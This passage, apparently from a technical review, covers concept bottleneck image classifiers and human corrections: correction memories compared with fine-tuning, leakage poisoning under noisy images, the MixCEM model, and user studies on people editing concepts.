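Storing a correction takes no training, so a memory can use it immediately. After one pass through the data, fine-tuning reached 67.4% on the altered CUB photographs and 70.6% on the coloured digits, both below the memory's results. It overtook the memory only with longer training (ten passes for CUB and five for the digits). That training takes little computing for models this small, so avoiding it matters mainly for much larger models or for systems that need updating after every few corrections.

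The better argument for storing corrections in a memory is that a person can read and undo them. If a radiologist finds that a colleague misread an x-ray, she can delete the colleague's correction, and later predictions won't use it. Fine-tuning spreads a correction across many of the network's weights, so there is no single entry to delete.

But a wrong correction affects every later image that falls near it until somebody finds the error, whereas in an ordinary CBM it would affect only one prediction. Steinmann and colleagues assumed that all answers were correct, and they warn that a malicious user could add false ones. Correct answers can also do harm when they are matched to the wrong image, as with the pigeon. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on the selected images fell as the memory grew, because more of the new images were close enough to a stored correction to match it.

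*COUNTERMEM* (2026) measured this problem in language-model agents that save lessons from earlier tasks. It used tasks that resemble an earlier one but differ in the condition that made the earlier correction right. The reported harm was 27.6% with an existing memory method and 11.8% with the new method. Image encodings could fail in the same way, since two photographs can look alike but differ in the one concept that the correction changes.

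Fine-tuning can damage predictions on images that look nothing like the corrected ones. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that training a medical image classifier on its failures can severely degrade what it learned before, and proposes calculating a restricted change to the weights instead. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested systems that combine vision and language. A method that stores its edits in a memory had almost no effect on unrelated images, but it barely generalised to new images of the edited subject. Fine-tuning the language model generalised much better.

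A system can also use both. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) does so for models that assign every pixel to a category such as sky or building. Its program looks for regions that resemble a corrected one and applies the same correction if the similarity is at least 0.85 and a second measure agrees. It passes weaker matches to a person. After people had corrected 50 images, the program applied 62% of edits automatically. That figure measures saved effort, not how many of the edits were right.

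Shaeri and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the corrections. On photographs from places that appeared in neither the training data nor the memory, one model's average overlap with the correct regions rose from 59.7% to 68.5%. These photographs are a fairer test of generalisation than altered copies of the same birds, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the fine-tuning.

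### Training on accumulated corrections

Xiong and colleagues object that a memory still corrects one image at a time and leaves the model unchanged. But changing the model's weights may not help with later images either. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that some interactive tools adjust a network's weights to suit a single image, and recommends recording this separately from training a model for later use.

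In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a CBM could keep learning from the kind of labels that interventions supply. They split the CUB training images into four equal blocks and trained a joint CBM on the first block with concept and species labels. They then updated the model on the other three with only concept labels, as if users had supplied them.

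One version of the update worked worse with all the concept labels than with half of them. Penaloza and colleagues believe that the detector's outputs drifted away from those the label predictor $f$ was trained on. The detector and $f$ had been trained together on the first block, and the new data had no species labels for retraining $f$. An independently trained $f$ should have less of this problem, since it learns from annotated concept values, and better concept predictions would be closer to those.

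Their remedy ties the new detector to the previous one. The program draws a value for each concept at random, using the detector's own probability, and learns from the correction only if the two disagree. For a concept that the person marks as present, the loss is then

$$-\log \sigma(\ell - \ell_0),$$

where $\ell$ is the concept's current logit and $\ell_0$ its logit in the previous version of the model. Setting $\ell_0$ to 0 removes the tie. Suppose the previous detector gave "webbed feet" a probability of 0.2, and training has raised it to 0.5. Without the tie, the loss still pushes the logit up with a strength of $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. With it, the strength is only 0.2, because the detector has already moved a long way from where it started. In the experiment, this let the model benefit from all the new concept labels.

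The method also tolerates some wrong labels, which matters if users make mistakes. In a separate test of ordinary training, the researchers flipped concept labels more often where CUB's annotators were less sure. A CBM's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% with the standard loss, and from 80.0% to 79.3% with the new loss. Real corrections would still be harder to learn from than these blocks of training images, because users mostly correct images that the model gets wrong, and often only a few concepts in each.

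Retraining after every batch of corrections can be slow. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate what retraining would have done without carrying it out. If $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, the update for a set of corrected training labels is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1} \sum \big(\nabla L_C(\text{corrected label}) - \nabla L_C(\text{old label})\big).$$

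Each gradient $\nabla L_C$ describes how the concept error changes with the weights, and $H$ describes how quickly the gradients change. The difference between the gradients gives the direction of the update, and $H^{-1}$ sets its size. The program then adjusts $f$ in a similar way, because the inputs to $f$ have changed.

On the knee x-rays, this cut the time for an update from 298 minutes to 2.4. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.881, compared with 0.883 after full retraining. On CUB, an update took 39 seconds instead of 86 minutes. These tests changed one concept label in only 3% of the training images, so even full retraining would hardly have changed the model. In a harder test, the researchers flipped 10% of CUB's concept labels and corrected them over ten rounds. The quick updates stayed close to full retraining in every round, and their errors did not appear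 to build up.

Lin and colleagues suggest adding images that users have corrected to the training data in the same way. In their closest test of this, they held back 10% of the training images and added them later. On the x-rays, this update took 2.5 minutes, compared with 324 for full retraining, and the results again matched. But the added images were a random sample with complete annotations, and they compared the updated model with a retrained one, not with the model before the update. The test therefore shows that the faster update is a good substitute for retraining, but it doesn't measure how much a user's corrections would improve predictions on the next patient's x-ray.

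For medical use, *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that any learning from corrections should be reversible. It proposes a separate monitor that accepts each update or rolls it back. The monitor must stay fixed and must not learn from the clinician response that triggered the update, because a mistaken correction could otherwise change both the model and the monitor.

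## Do corrections still work on images unlike the training data?

A person's help is most useful where a model does worst, which tends to be on images unlike its training data. For example, a radiologist can often read a grainy x-ray that a classifier gets wrong. But most tests of corrections use images from the same collection as the training data, where the usual failure is a few wrong concept values in an otherwise ordinary photograph, such as the waterbird with its feet in shadow. The detector's other outputs for that photograph are in the range that $f$ has learned to use. In a grainy photograph, all of the detector's outputs may be wrong, and a person can correct only those that represent named concepts.

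Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, is the first to study corrections under distribution shift, where the images a model receives differ systematically from its training images. They found that several of the models that did best on familiar images gained little from corrections on unfamiliar ones.

### How leaked information turns harmful

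Models with a residual channel or concept embeddings are the ones at risk. Suppose an embedding model for waterbirds has an incomplete concept set, and its "present" vector for "webbed feet" adds 3 points to the waterbird score on a clear photograph of a waterbird. Two of those points are the same for every image. The third comes from leaked information about the bird's body shape, which isn't on the concept list. That information makes the model more accurate.

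When noise is added to the photograph, the network computes the leaked part from pixels unlike those it was trained on. It produces −5 instead of +1, far outside the range that $f$ learned from. A person can still make out the webbing and answers "present", so the model switches to the "present" vector. That vector now adds 2 − 5 = −3 points, so the correct answer lowers the correct label's score. Correcting more concepts may not help, because the network computes their vectors from the same noisy pixels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. With the crows and starlings, correcting "black wing" did harm by erasing leaked information, whereas here the harm comes from leaked information that survives the correction.

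Corrections to a strict bottleneck still work on images unlike the training data, because $f$ receives only the concepts. If a person corrects "webbed feet" to present, it enters $f$ as 1 whatever the photograph looks like. Once a person has corrected every concept, $f$ receives the same input as it would for a clear picture, so the image has no influence on the label.

The clearest evidence comes from Animals with Attributes 2. The researchers added "salt and pepper" noise to the test images, which set as many as 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum. After an oracle had corrected all 85 attributes, an ordinary CBM was 99.5% accurate on both clear and noisy images. A concept embedding model was 98.9% accurate on the clear images but 44.8% accurate on the noisy ones. Since every attribute had its true value in both cases, only the image information in the embedding model's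 vectors can explain the drop in accuracy.

### How MixCEM limits the damage

The proposed remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), splits each concept vector into two parts:

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x)$$

The first part, $\bar{c}_i^{+}$, is a learned vector that is the same for every image. The second, $r_i^{+}(x)$, depends on the image and can carry leaked information. $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the detector's prediction for the concept. It is 0 when the predicted probability is 0 or 1, and it is 1 when the probability is 0.5. The more uncertain the prediction is, the less of the image-specific part reaches $f$. The "absent" vector has the same form.

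This relies on unfamiliar images making the detector less certain, which the researchers observed on noisy CUB photographs. For the waterbird, the gate would have these effects once a person answers "present":

| Photograph | Detector's probability | Share of image-specific part kept | Image-specific part | Points added without gate | Points added with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.71 | +1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
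| Noisy, detector unsure | 0.40 | 0.03 | −5 | −3.0 | 1.9 |
| Noisy, detector confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.71 | −5 | −3.0 | −1.6 |

The person's answer decides which vector the model uses, but the gate still depends on the detector's original uncertainty. In the second row, the gate removes nearly all of the harmful effect. In the third, the detector predicts with high confidence that the feet aren't webbed, so the gate stays mostly open and the person's correct answer still makes the model less likely to predict "waterbird".

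To reduce such overconfidence, the researchers calibrated the probabilities after training. They used validation images to rescale each concept's logit so that the predicted probabilities better matched how often the concept was present. This helped mainly on noisy images, especially with incomplete concept sets. It lowered accuracy on CelebA, so they left it out there.

Training also prepares $f$ to work without the image-specific parts. The objective is

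$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda_c\, L_C\big(\hat{p},\, c\big) + \lambda_p\, L_Y\big(f(\bar{c}),\, y\big).$$

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary jointly trained CBM. In the third, $\bar{c}$ contains only the fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concept values, so this term trains the model to predict the label from the concepts alone. The full-correction loss described earlier also supplies every true value, but it keeps the residual channel. MixCEM also deletes image-specific parts at random during training. When in use, the model averages 50 predictions, each made with different random deletions.

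The third term seems to account for much of the model's response to corrections. In a smaller experiment on CUB, setting $\lambda_p$ low made corrections less effective on both clear and noisy images. The model still responded strongly to corrections when $\lambda_c$ was set to 0, which removes the penalty for wrong concepts.

### Accuracy on clear and noisy birds

The most demanding test for a strict bottleneck is the version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, in seven groups. An oracle corrected the groups in random order. The last row is a separate network that never receives the image and predicts the species from the oracle's answers alone:

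| Model | Clear, no corrections | Clear, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, 40% of groups | Noisy, 60% of groups | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 23.4% | 49.5% | 79.6% |
| CBM with residual channel | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 29.7% | 44.6% |
| Intervention-aware embedding model | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 29.8% | 54.2% | 78.0% |
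| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 40.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
| Answers alone | 0.5% | 87.6% | 0.5% | 18.7% | 55.5% | 87.6% |

The residual channel raises the ordinary CBM's accuracy on clear photographs by 16 points before corrections. On noisy photographs, it lowers accuracy by 55 points once every concept is correct. A developer who tested only on clear photographs would therefore choose the model with the residual channel, which is the worse of the two for noisy conditions.

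The last row gives a useful minimum. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that a model given some correct concept values should predict at least as well as the best classifier that receives only those values. Otherwise, a user would do better to ignore the image. The concept embedding model falls below this minimum once 40% of the groups are correct. The ordinary CBM and the intervention-aware model, which learned from simulated corrections, fall below it at 60%. MixCEM stays above it throughout, so it must benefit from information in the noisy image or from fixed vectors that make the correct values more useful.

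MixCEM's advantage before any correction has little practical value, since 11.6% accuracy is still far too low. MixCEM can help a person get a noisy image classified correctly, but the person has to supply many answers. Even with 60% of the concept groups corrected, it misclassifies almost a third of the birds.

### Results on the other tasks

The full comparison covered six tasks. These are the accuracies on noisy images, averaged over the whole series of corrections:

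| Task and number of concepts | Ordinary CBM | Concept embedding model | MixCEM | MixCEM's closest or best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 | 72.3% | 66.5% | 82.2% | 80.2% (intervention-aware) |
| CUB, 22 | 39.4% | 24.9% | 54.5% | 43.3% (intervention-aware) |
| Animals, 85 | 71.3% | 31.6% | 77.2% | 75.4% (post-hoc CBM) |
| Animals, 9 | 42.9% | 27.0% | 53.1% | 49.1% (post-hoc CBM with residual channel) |
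| CIFAR-10, 143 | 71.3% | 57.3% | 68.5% | 71.3% (ordinary CBM) |
| CelebA, 6 | 23.6% | 9.0% | 32.0% | 32.6% (probabilistic CBM) |

MixCEM beats the standard embedding model in every comparison, by 11 to 46 points. Its lead over the best alternative is much smaller, at about two points with complete concept sets, where a simpler model with no leakage path comes close on the animal images. That lead is largest, at 11 points, with the short CUB concept list, because a model there needs leaked information on clear images but must stop using it on noisy ones.

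The researchers write that MixCEM has the largest area under the correction curve on every task, but their figures show exceptions. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary CBM did better at every reported level of correction from 20% upwards. The researchers attribute MixCEM's weak result there to errors in the concept labels, which came from CLIP. On noisy CelebA images, the probabilistic CBM was level with MixCEM, given the variation between training runs. After a person corrects a concept, the probabilistic CBM represents their answer with a learned average vector that is the same for every image, so the vector has no image-specific part that could be wrong. On clear images, the intervention-aware model was slightly ahead of MixCEM on CUB with all 112 concepts, CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

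Results on the animal dataset with only nine attributes show why accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images should be reported separately. As the oracle corrected the ordinary CBM's concepts, accuracy on clear images *fell* from 76.3% to 69.6% because the corrections erased leaked information that had been helping. Accuracy on noisy images rose from 15.4% to the same 69.6%, since the corrections replaced values that had become almost useless. An average over a mixed set of images would hide the drop on clear ones. MixCEM improved on both, from 88.7% to 98.0% on clear images and from 16.7% to 83.7% on noisy ones. The remaining 14-point gap is typical of MixCEM with incomplete concept sets. It avoids most of the harm from leaked information but can't recover all the useful information that the noise destroyed.

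All of these figures assume that a person can still identify the concepts the model gets wrong, since noise never affects the oracle's answers. A little speckle probably wouldn't stop a birdwatcher from recognising a red wing, but heavier damage would. People can't correct a concept if they can't tell whether it is present, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may then fail to block the poisoning.

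### Shifts other than noise

MixCEM was also the most accurate model on CUB and the animal dataset when the researchers blurred the images, rotated and rescaled them, or reduced their resolution. When they shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the other two embedding models.

A larger change replaced handwritten digits with photographed house numbers at test time, the same change on which Steinmann and colleagues' memory of corrections had performed poorly. The models were trained to predict whether the total of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a quarter of the maximum, with the identities of only five digits as concepts. Once the oracle had corrected all five, MixCEM's area under the ROC curve was about 3 points above the probabilistic CBM's and 7 above the intervention-aware model's. It was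 31 points above the standard embedding model's, but the researchers had trouble getting that model to work on this task at all.

MixCEM had mixed results on images with swapped backgrounds. On TravelingBirds with the full concept list, the ordinary CBM, the probabilistic CBM and the CBM with a residual channel were all more accurate than MixCEM before corrections. With a shortened list, MixCEM was the most accurate, and after full correction it beat the intervention-aware model by more than ten points. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations leave a model less room to learn the backgrounds. The gate may also be less useful here than on noisy images. A sharp photograph of a blackbird in a sauna may not make the detector uncertain, and the misleading background would then pass through, as in the third row of the waterbird table.

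Correcting every concept in a strict bottleneck does not protect against shifts that change how concepts relate to labels. If a second hospital grades arthritis by a different convention, $f$ will return the wrong grade even if every finding is correct. The robots with unfamiliar foot shapes had a related problem, because the concept list had no entry for what was new about them.

### Medical images and adaptation without a person

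Images from another hospital can combine several of these shifts, since the scanner, sample preparation and patients may all differ. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues, in its review of earlier work, that interventions on unfamiliar medical images often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve performance across datasets. The review gives no figures for this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the noise experiments, but it concerns conditions much closer to real use. The paper also argues that the memory method of Steinmann and colleagues doesn't adequately handle shifts in the concepts themselves.

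Earlier medical work tried to make the model more robust before anyone corrected it. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs for white blood cell and skin images to prioritize the concepts clinicians consider most important. This improved classification on datasets that other laboratories had prepared differently. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) drew its concepts from medical texts and added a training term that pulls the model's weights towards known medical associations.

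Both methods are meant to keep a model from learning quirks of one hospital's images, but neither result measures how well corrections work afterwards. A change that makes a model more accurate before any corrections can also make it less responsive to them, as happened with the robot classifier that had the mistaken constraint on knees.

Another option is to adjust the concept layer after deployment, using the new images. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) observed that CBMs built on large pretrained networks can match those networks' accuracy on familiar data but often fall behind when the data shifts. Its method, CONDA, adapts the CBM at test time and is meant to handle both low-level shifts, such as noise, and concept-level shifts, in which a class becomes associated with different concepts. It can also add residual concepts for information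 missing from the original list, and it uses automatic annotation to suggest what they mean.

Adaptation of this kind could help with the thousands of images that no specialist has time to correct, whereas MixCEM mainly helps once someone corrects a concept. But the model adapts without correct labels, so it may reinforce its own mistakes. Its residual concepts are also another path from the image to the label. If they are wrong on the next batch of images, correcting only the original concepts won't fix them, which is how leakage poisoning arises.

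## Do interventions help when real people make them?

Nearly every correction described so far came from an oracle. A real person has to notice that a concept value looks wrong, work out the true value, and decide that changing it is worth the effort. People make mistakes, hesitate, get tired, and sometimes never correct a concept. They also usually make the final decision themselves, so fixing the model's label doesn't improve that decision if they ignore the label.

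Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish two uses of a CBM. In decision support, the model advises an expert, and it is useful if the expert's decisions improve. In automation, the model decides the easy cases and refers the rest to a person, and it is useful if it saves work. For automation, they count every concept a person checks as a cost:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of cases the model decides} - \text{average share of concepts a person checks}.$$

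Suppose a model can decide 20% of cases alone, and another 20% if a person checks two of its 27 concepts in each remaining case. The checks take 0.8 × 2/27, or about 6%, of the total work, so the work saved rises from 20% to 34%. If the person had to check ten concepts per case, the checks would take 30%, and the work saved would fall to 10%, less than the 20% saved with no checks.

### Two sparrows and four levels of help

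*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two studies that tested decision support on a total of 705 people. In one, 342 people had to tell apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. They saw three example photographs of each species and then classified ten new photographs, without learning whether their answers were right.

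The researchers split people into four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw the label that a CBM predicted. The third also saw which of six concepts the CBM had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts with a click and watch the label update. Three of the concepts, such as "plain sides", pointed to Le Conte's sparrow, and the other three, such as "striped chest", pointed to the Savannah sparrow. The researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all the relevant parts of the bird. For each person, they drew eight that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

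| Help from the model | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but the label-only group did not. The three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another. The study is therefore good evidence that people do better with a CBM whose concepts they can see than with no help, but not that showing or editing concepts works better than showing the label alone.

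The model on its own would have scored 80%, so people who could edit its concepts did only three points better. The model did far better when Bogani and colleagues gave its label predictor the annotated values of all six concepts, classifying all 59 test photographs of the two species correctly.

The last column of the table suggests one reason the gain was small. Help made people more accurate when the model was right, but it seems to have misled some of them when the model was wrong. Being able to edit may have reduced this harm, although none of the differences in that column were statistically significant.

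### What people did with the editing feature

About 35% of the people who could edit concepts never did. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. Those who made edits must therefore have changed about half of the wrong values they saw.

People clearly aimed their edits at mistakes, but changing even 5% of correct values matters because correct values usually outnumber wrong ones. If one of the six values is wrong, a person editing at these rates fixes 0.33 wrong values on average and spoils 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 correct ones, so the expected number of errors falls only from 1 to 0.92. Some changes to correct values were probably experiments, since the instructions encouraged people to explore how the label responded.

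When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, just significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more motivated than those who don't, and the label-only group still included its less motivated members.

Bogani and colleagues doubt that self-selection explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors made less difference in their other study, where 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In that study, leaving them out raised the editing group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the group without help, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 times in the sparrow study. But motivated people could produce much of this pattern even if editing had no effect.

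Comparing the same people's answers on different birds avoids part of this problem. Accuracy was 88% on birds for which people edited at least one concept and 79% on the others. The difference remained after the researchers excluded people who never edited and allowed for differences between people and between photographs. Even so, people may have edited mostly when they felt sure of what they saw. In the safest comparison, between everyone who could edit the concepts and everyone who could only view the same concepts, accuracy differed by one percentage point.

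The comparison with unaided people has a different weakness, which is that it may understate how much the model helps. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the participants they recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The exclusions probably made that group unusually attentive. The researchers also assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups, rather than at random, to even out the numbers, but the results were the same for the 400 people assigned at random.

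In the email study, accuracy was 83% whether or not people could edit the concepts, and people were about as accurate on emails where they made edits as on emails where they didn't. The concepts included "operational tone" and "time pressure", which are harder to judge than whether a bird has a striped chest. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves, they agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the bird labels.

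### Card players and dermatologists

An earlier pair of studies also found little benefit from editing. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 104 non-experts to play blackjack with advice from a CBM. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and its label was the best move according to a strategy guide. Half used a model that was 98.9% accurate, and half used one that was 81.3% accurate.

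Of the 52 people who could edit concepts, 23 did. The table shows how often the players chose the best move, leaving out the groups that also saw saliency maps:

| What players could see or do | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| See the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| See the concepts too | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Edit the concepts, but never did | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edit the concepts, and did | 83.8% | 84.3% |

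Players made significantly better choices when they were shown the concepts, but not when they edited them. Editing seemed to help only with the less accurate model, which gave players more to correct. These results are very uncertain because each experimental group had just 13 people, and fewer once Furby and colleagues separated editors from non-editors.

In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth. All of them could edit the model's 22 concepts, and seven did. The seven who made edits were 78.6% accurate and the other five 78.0%, compared with 70% for the model on these images. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's label.

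In both studies, people's edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the recomputed label usually didn't improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently than people do. The harm from correcting only some of the concepts, which Verghese and colleagues studied, could also explain it, since people edited only two or three concepts on a typical image or hand of cards. Furby and colleagues also classified about two-thirds of the card players' edits and half of the dermatologists' as attempts to explore how the model responded or to express doubt, rather than to correct a concept.

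People edited less often as the sessions went on. They may have learned how the model behaved or lost interest. Losing interest probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because card players kept making about two edits per hand when the model had misread the cards.

Bogani and colleagues point out that these studies lacked important control groups. In the dermatology study, everyone saw the label and the concepts and could edit them, so nobody can tell which of these helped, or whether the doctors would have done as well alone. The card players played one game without the model, in which they chose the best move 74.4% of the time. But that game always came first, so some of the later improvement may be due to practice. The interface also used sliders for concepts that can only be true or false, so players may not have known what a middle position meant.

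### When people are unsure

A slider at least lets people express doubt. In most experiments the oracle labels each concept only "present" or "absent", but a person looking at a bird's feet in deep shadow may want to answer "probably webbed". The program then has to turn "probably" into a number.

In the toy waterbird classifier, this choice determines the label. Setting the forest bird's "webbed feet" to 1 gave a score of 0.1, just enough for "waterbird". If "probably" means 0.7, the score is −0.5, and the model still predicts "landbird". The person would have to be more than 95% sure to change the label. It is reasonable for a doubtful answer to change the score less, but the label then depends on a number the person didn't choose.

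*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested interventions using the original CUB annotations, in which people marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Changing the number assigned to "probably" sometimes greatly changed how much interventions helped a concept embedding model. Someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may also be certain that the beak isn't rounded, and interventions were much less effective when the doubt was spread over every beak shape.

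To get more precise answers, the researchers asked 89 people to consider two birds each and give a probability for every plausible value in all 28 concept groups. This produced 4,984 sets of answers, which they released as CUB-S. People tended to give unlikely values too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Part of this apparent error may come from checking the answers against species averages, since a person who can't see a bird's tail is right to be unsure about it even if the average for its species is clear.

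When Collins and colleagues used these answers as interventions, some corrected the model's label and others changed a correct label to a wrong one. This happened even when the program chose its questions using advance information about which would help most. Answers averaged over a whole species worked much better than one person's answers about one photograph. This is further evidence that experiments with CUB's species-level labels overstate what a single user can contribute.

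Training the model on uncertain concept labels made it somewhat better at using uncertain answers, but training with too much uncertainty made it worse. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even a moderate rate of mistakes in the training labels makes interventions less effective.

### How many concepts can a person check?

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which asked 125 people to identify which concepts were present in images. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in each image when they had eight to consider, but only 56.8% when they had 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

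These people were reading explanations of a classifier, not correcting a CBM, but someone who overlooks a concept can't correct it either. A limit of 32 concepts would rule out showing people the full lists of many CBMs, including the usual 112 concepts for CUB. Shortening the list also causes a problem, because an incomplete concept set encourages leakage. A program can instead keep a long list and ask about only a few concepts per image. The choice of questions then matters more, and the program should ideally avoid those the person is likely to get wrong.

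### Learning when to ask a fallible expert

The rules for choosing questions described earlier assume that the answers will be right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs to take the expert's mistakes into account. For each concept and for the label, the model can either answer or ask the expert. The aim is to minimise the total of these costs:

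$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if the model is wrong, otherwise } 0 & \text{when the model answers} \\ \lambda + (1 \text{ if the expert is wrong, otherwise } 0) & \text{when it asks} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for consulting the expert. Consulting the expert lowers the expected loss only if the model's chance of being wrong is greater than the expert's chance of being wrong plus $\lambda$. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of misjudging the feet in shadow, and the expert has a 20% chance. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the expected loss from consulting the expert is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is less than the model's 0.30, so it is better to consult the expert. With $\lambda = 0.15$, that loss rises to 0.35, so it is better to use the model's prediction.

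The model learns these chances from training images that have both the true values and the expert's answers, so it can learn that an expert is good at identifying beaks but bad at identifying feet. An expert's average accuracy doesn't show such differences, which is why the two helpers could be equally accurate on the robots but not equally useful. This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a smoother one. They proved that minimising the smoother loss also minimises the original, provided that the concept detectors and the label predictor are trained independently and share no adjustable weights.

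They tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 for which people had labelled 10,000 images. The 16 concepts couldn't distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking questions, the model reached 98.4% accuracy while predicting 82% of the labels itself. It reached only 90.7% when it could ask only about concepts, and 91.9% when it could ask only about labels. With $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's. Real people provided the label answers, but an oracle answered the questions about concepts.

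On CUB, the researchers simulated mistaken answers about concepts, based on how sure the original annotators had been. With these mistakes, asking about concepts was no better than asking only about the species. But the simulated expert always knew the species, which made species questions unusually valuable. By contrast, the people in the sparrow study could see whether a chest was striped, but without help they named the wrong species 27% of the time.

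The method can still greatly reduce the number of questions. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the expert answered questions about five of the 112 concepts and got some wrong, but the answers still corrected the model's prediction of the species. Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert, and they count a question about a concept the same as a question about the label, although concept questions should usually be easier.

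### When is editing worth the effort?

Editing concepts takes effort, so people need a reason to do it. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, can easily judge the concepts, and are willing to use the feature. Their two studies differed in both how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were, so the results don't show which mattered more.

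Editing may also change how much people trust a model. In the sparrow study, people who could edit were more confident in their answers than people without help. Overall trust did not differ between the groups, but those who did edit gave the model a lower rating on whether it does the task better than a novice (a median of 4 out of 7, compared with 5 in the label-only group). The lower rating isn't necessarily a drawback, because the model is wrong on one image in five.

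Visible mistakes in the concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis limited to birds that the model had classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that people who could only look at the concepts seemed less likely to accept the label as the number of wrong concepts rose, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and the trend within each group was too uncertain to establish on its own.

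People may also trust the model too much. Furby and colleagues found that card players who edited concepts agreed with the model more often, but made better choices only when they used the less accurate model. The dermatologists agreed with the model's original label 82% of the time on images they didn't edit and 66% of the time on images they did. Furby and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of too much trust, since the model was right on only 70% of the images. But the doctors may have edited mainly when they already disagreed with the label, which would produce the same difference.

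In principle, editing concepts helps people most when they can judge the concepts better than the model but can't easily work out the label from them. Skirzyński and colleagues designed their robot task this way. Anyone can see whether a robot has knees, but few people could guess the rule that makes it a Glorp. The sparrow task was fairly similar. But dermatologists can often recognise a melanoma directly, and changing several of 22 concepts may take them longer than making the diagnosis.
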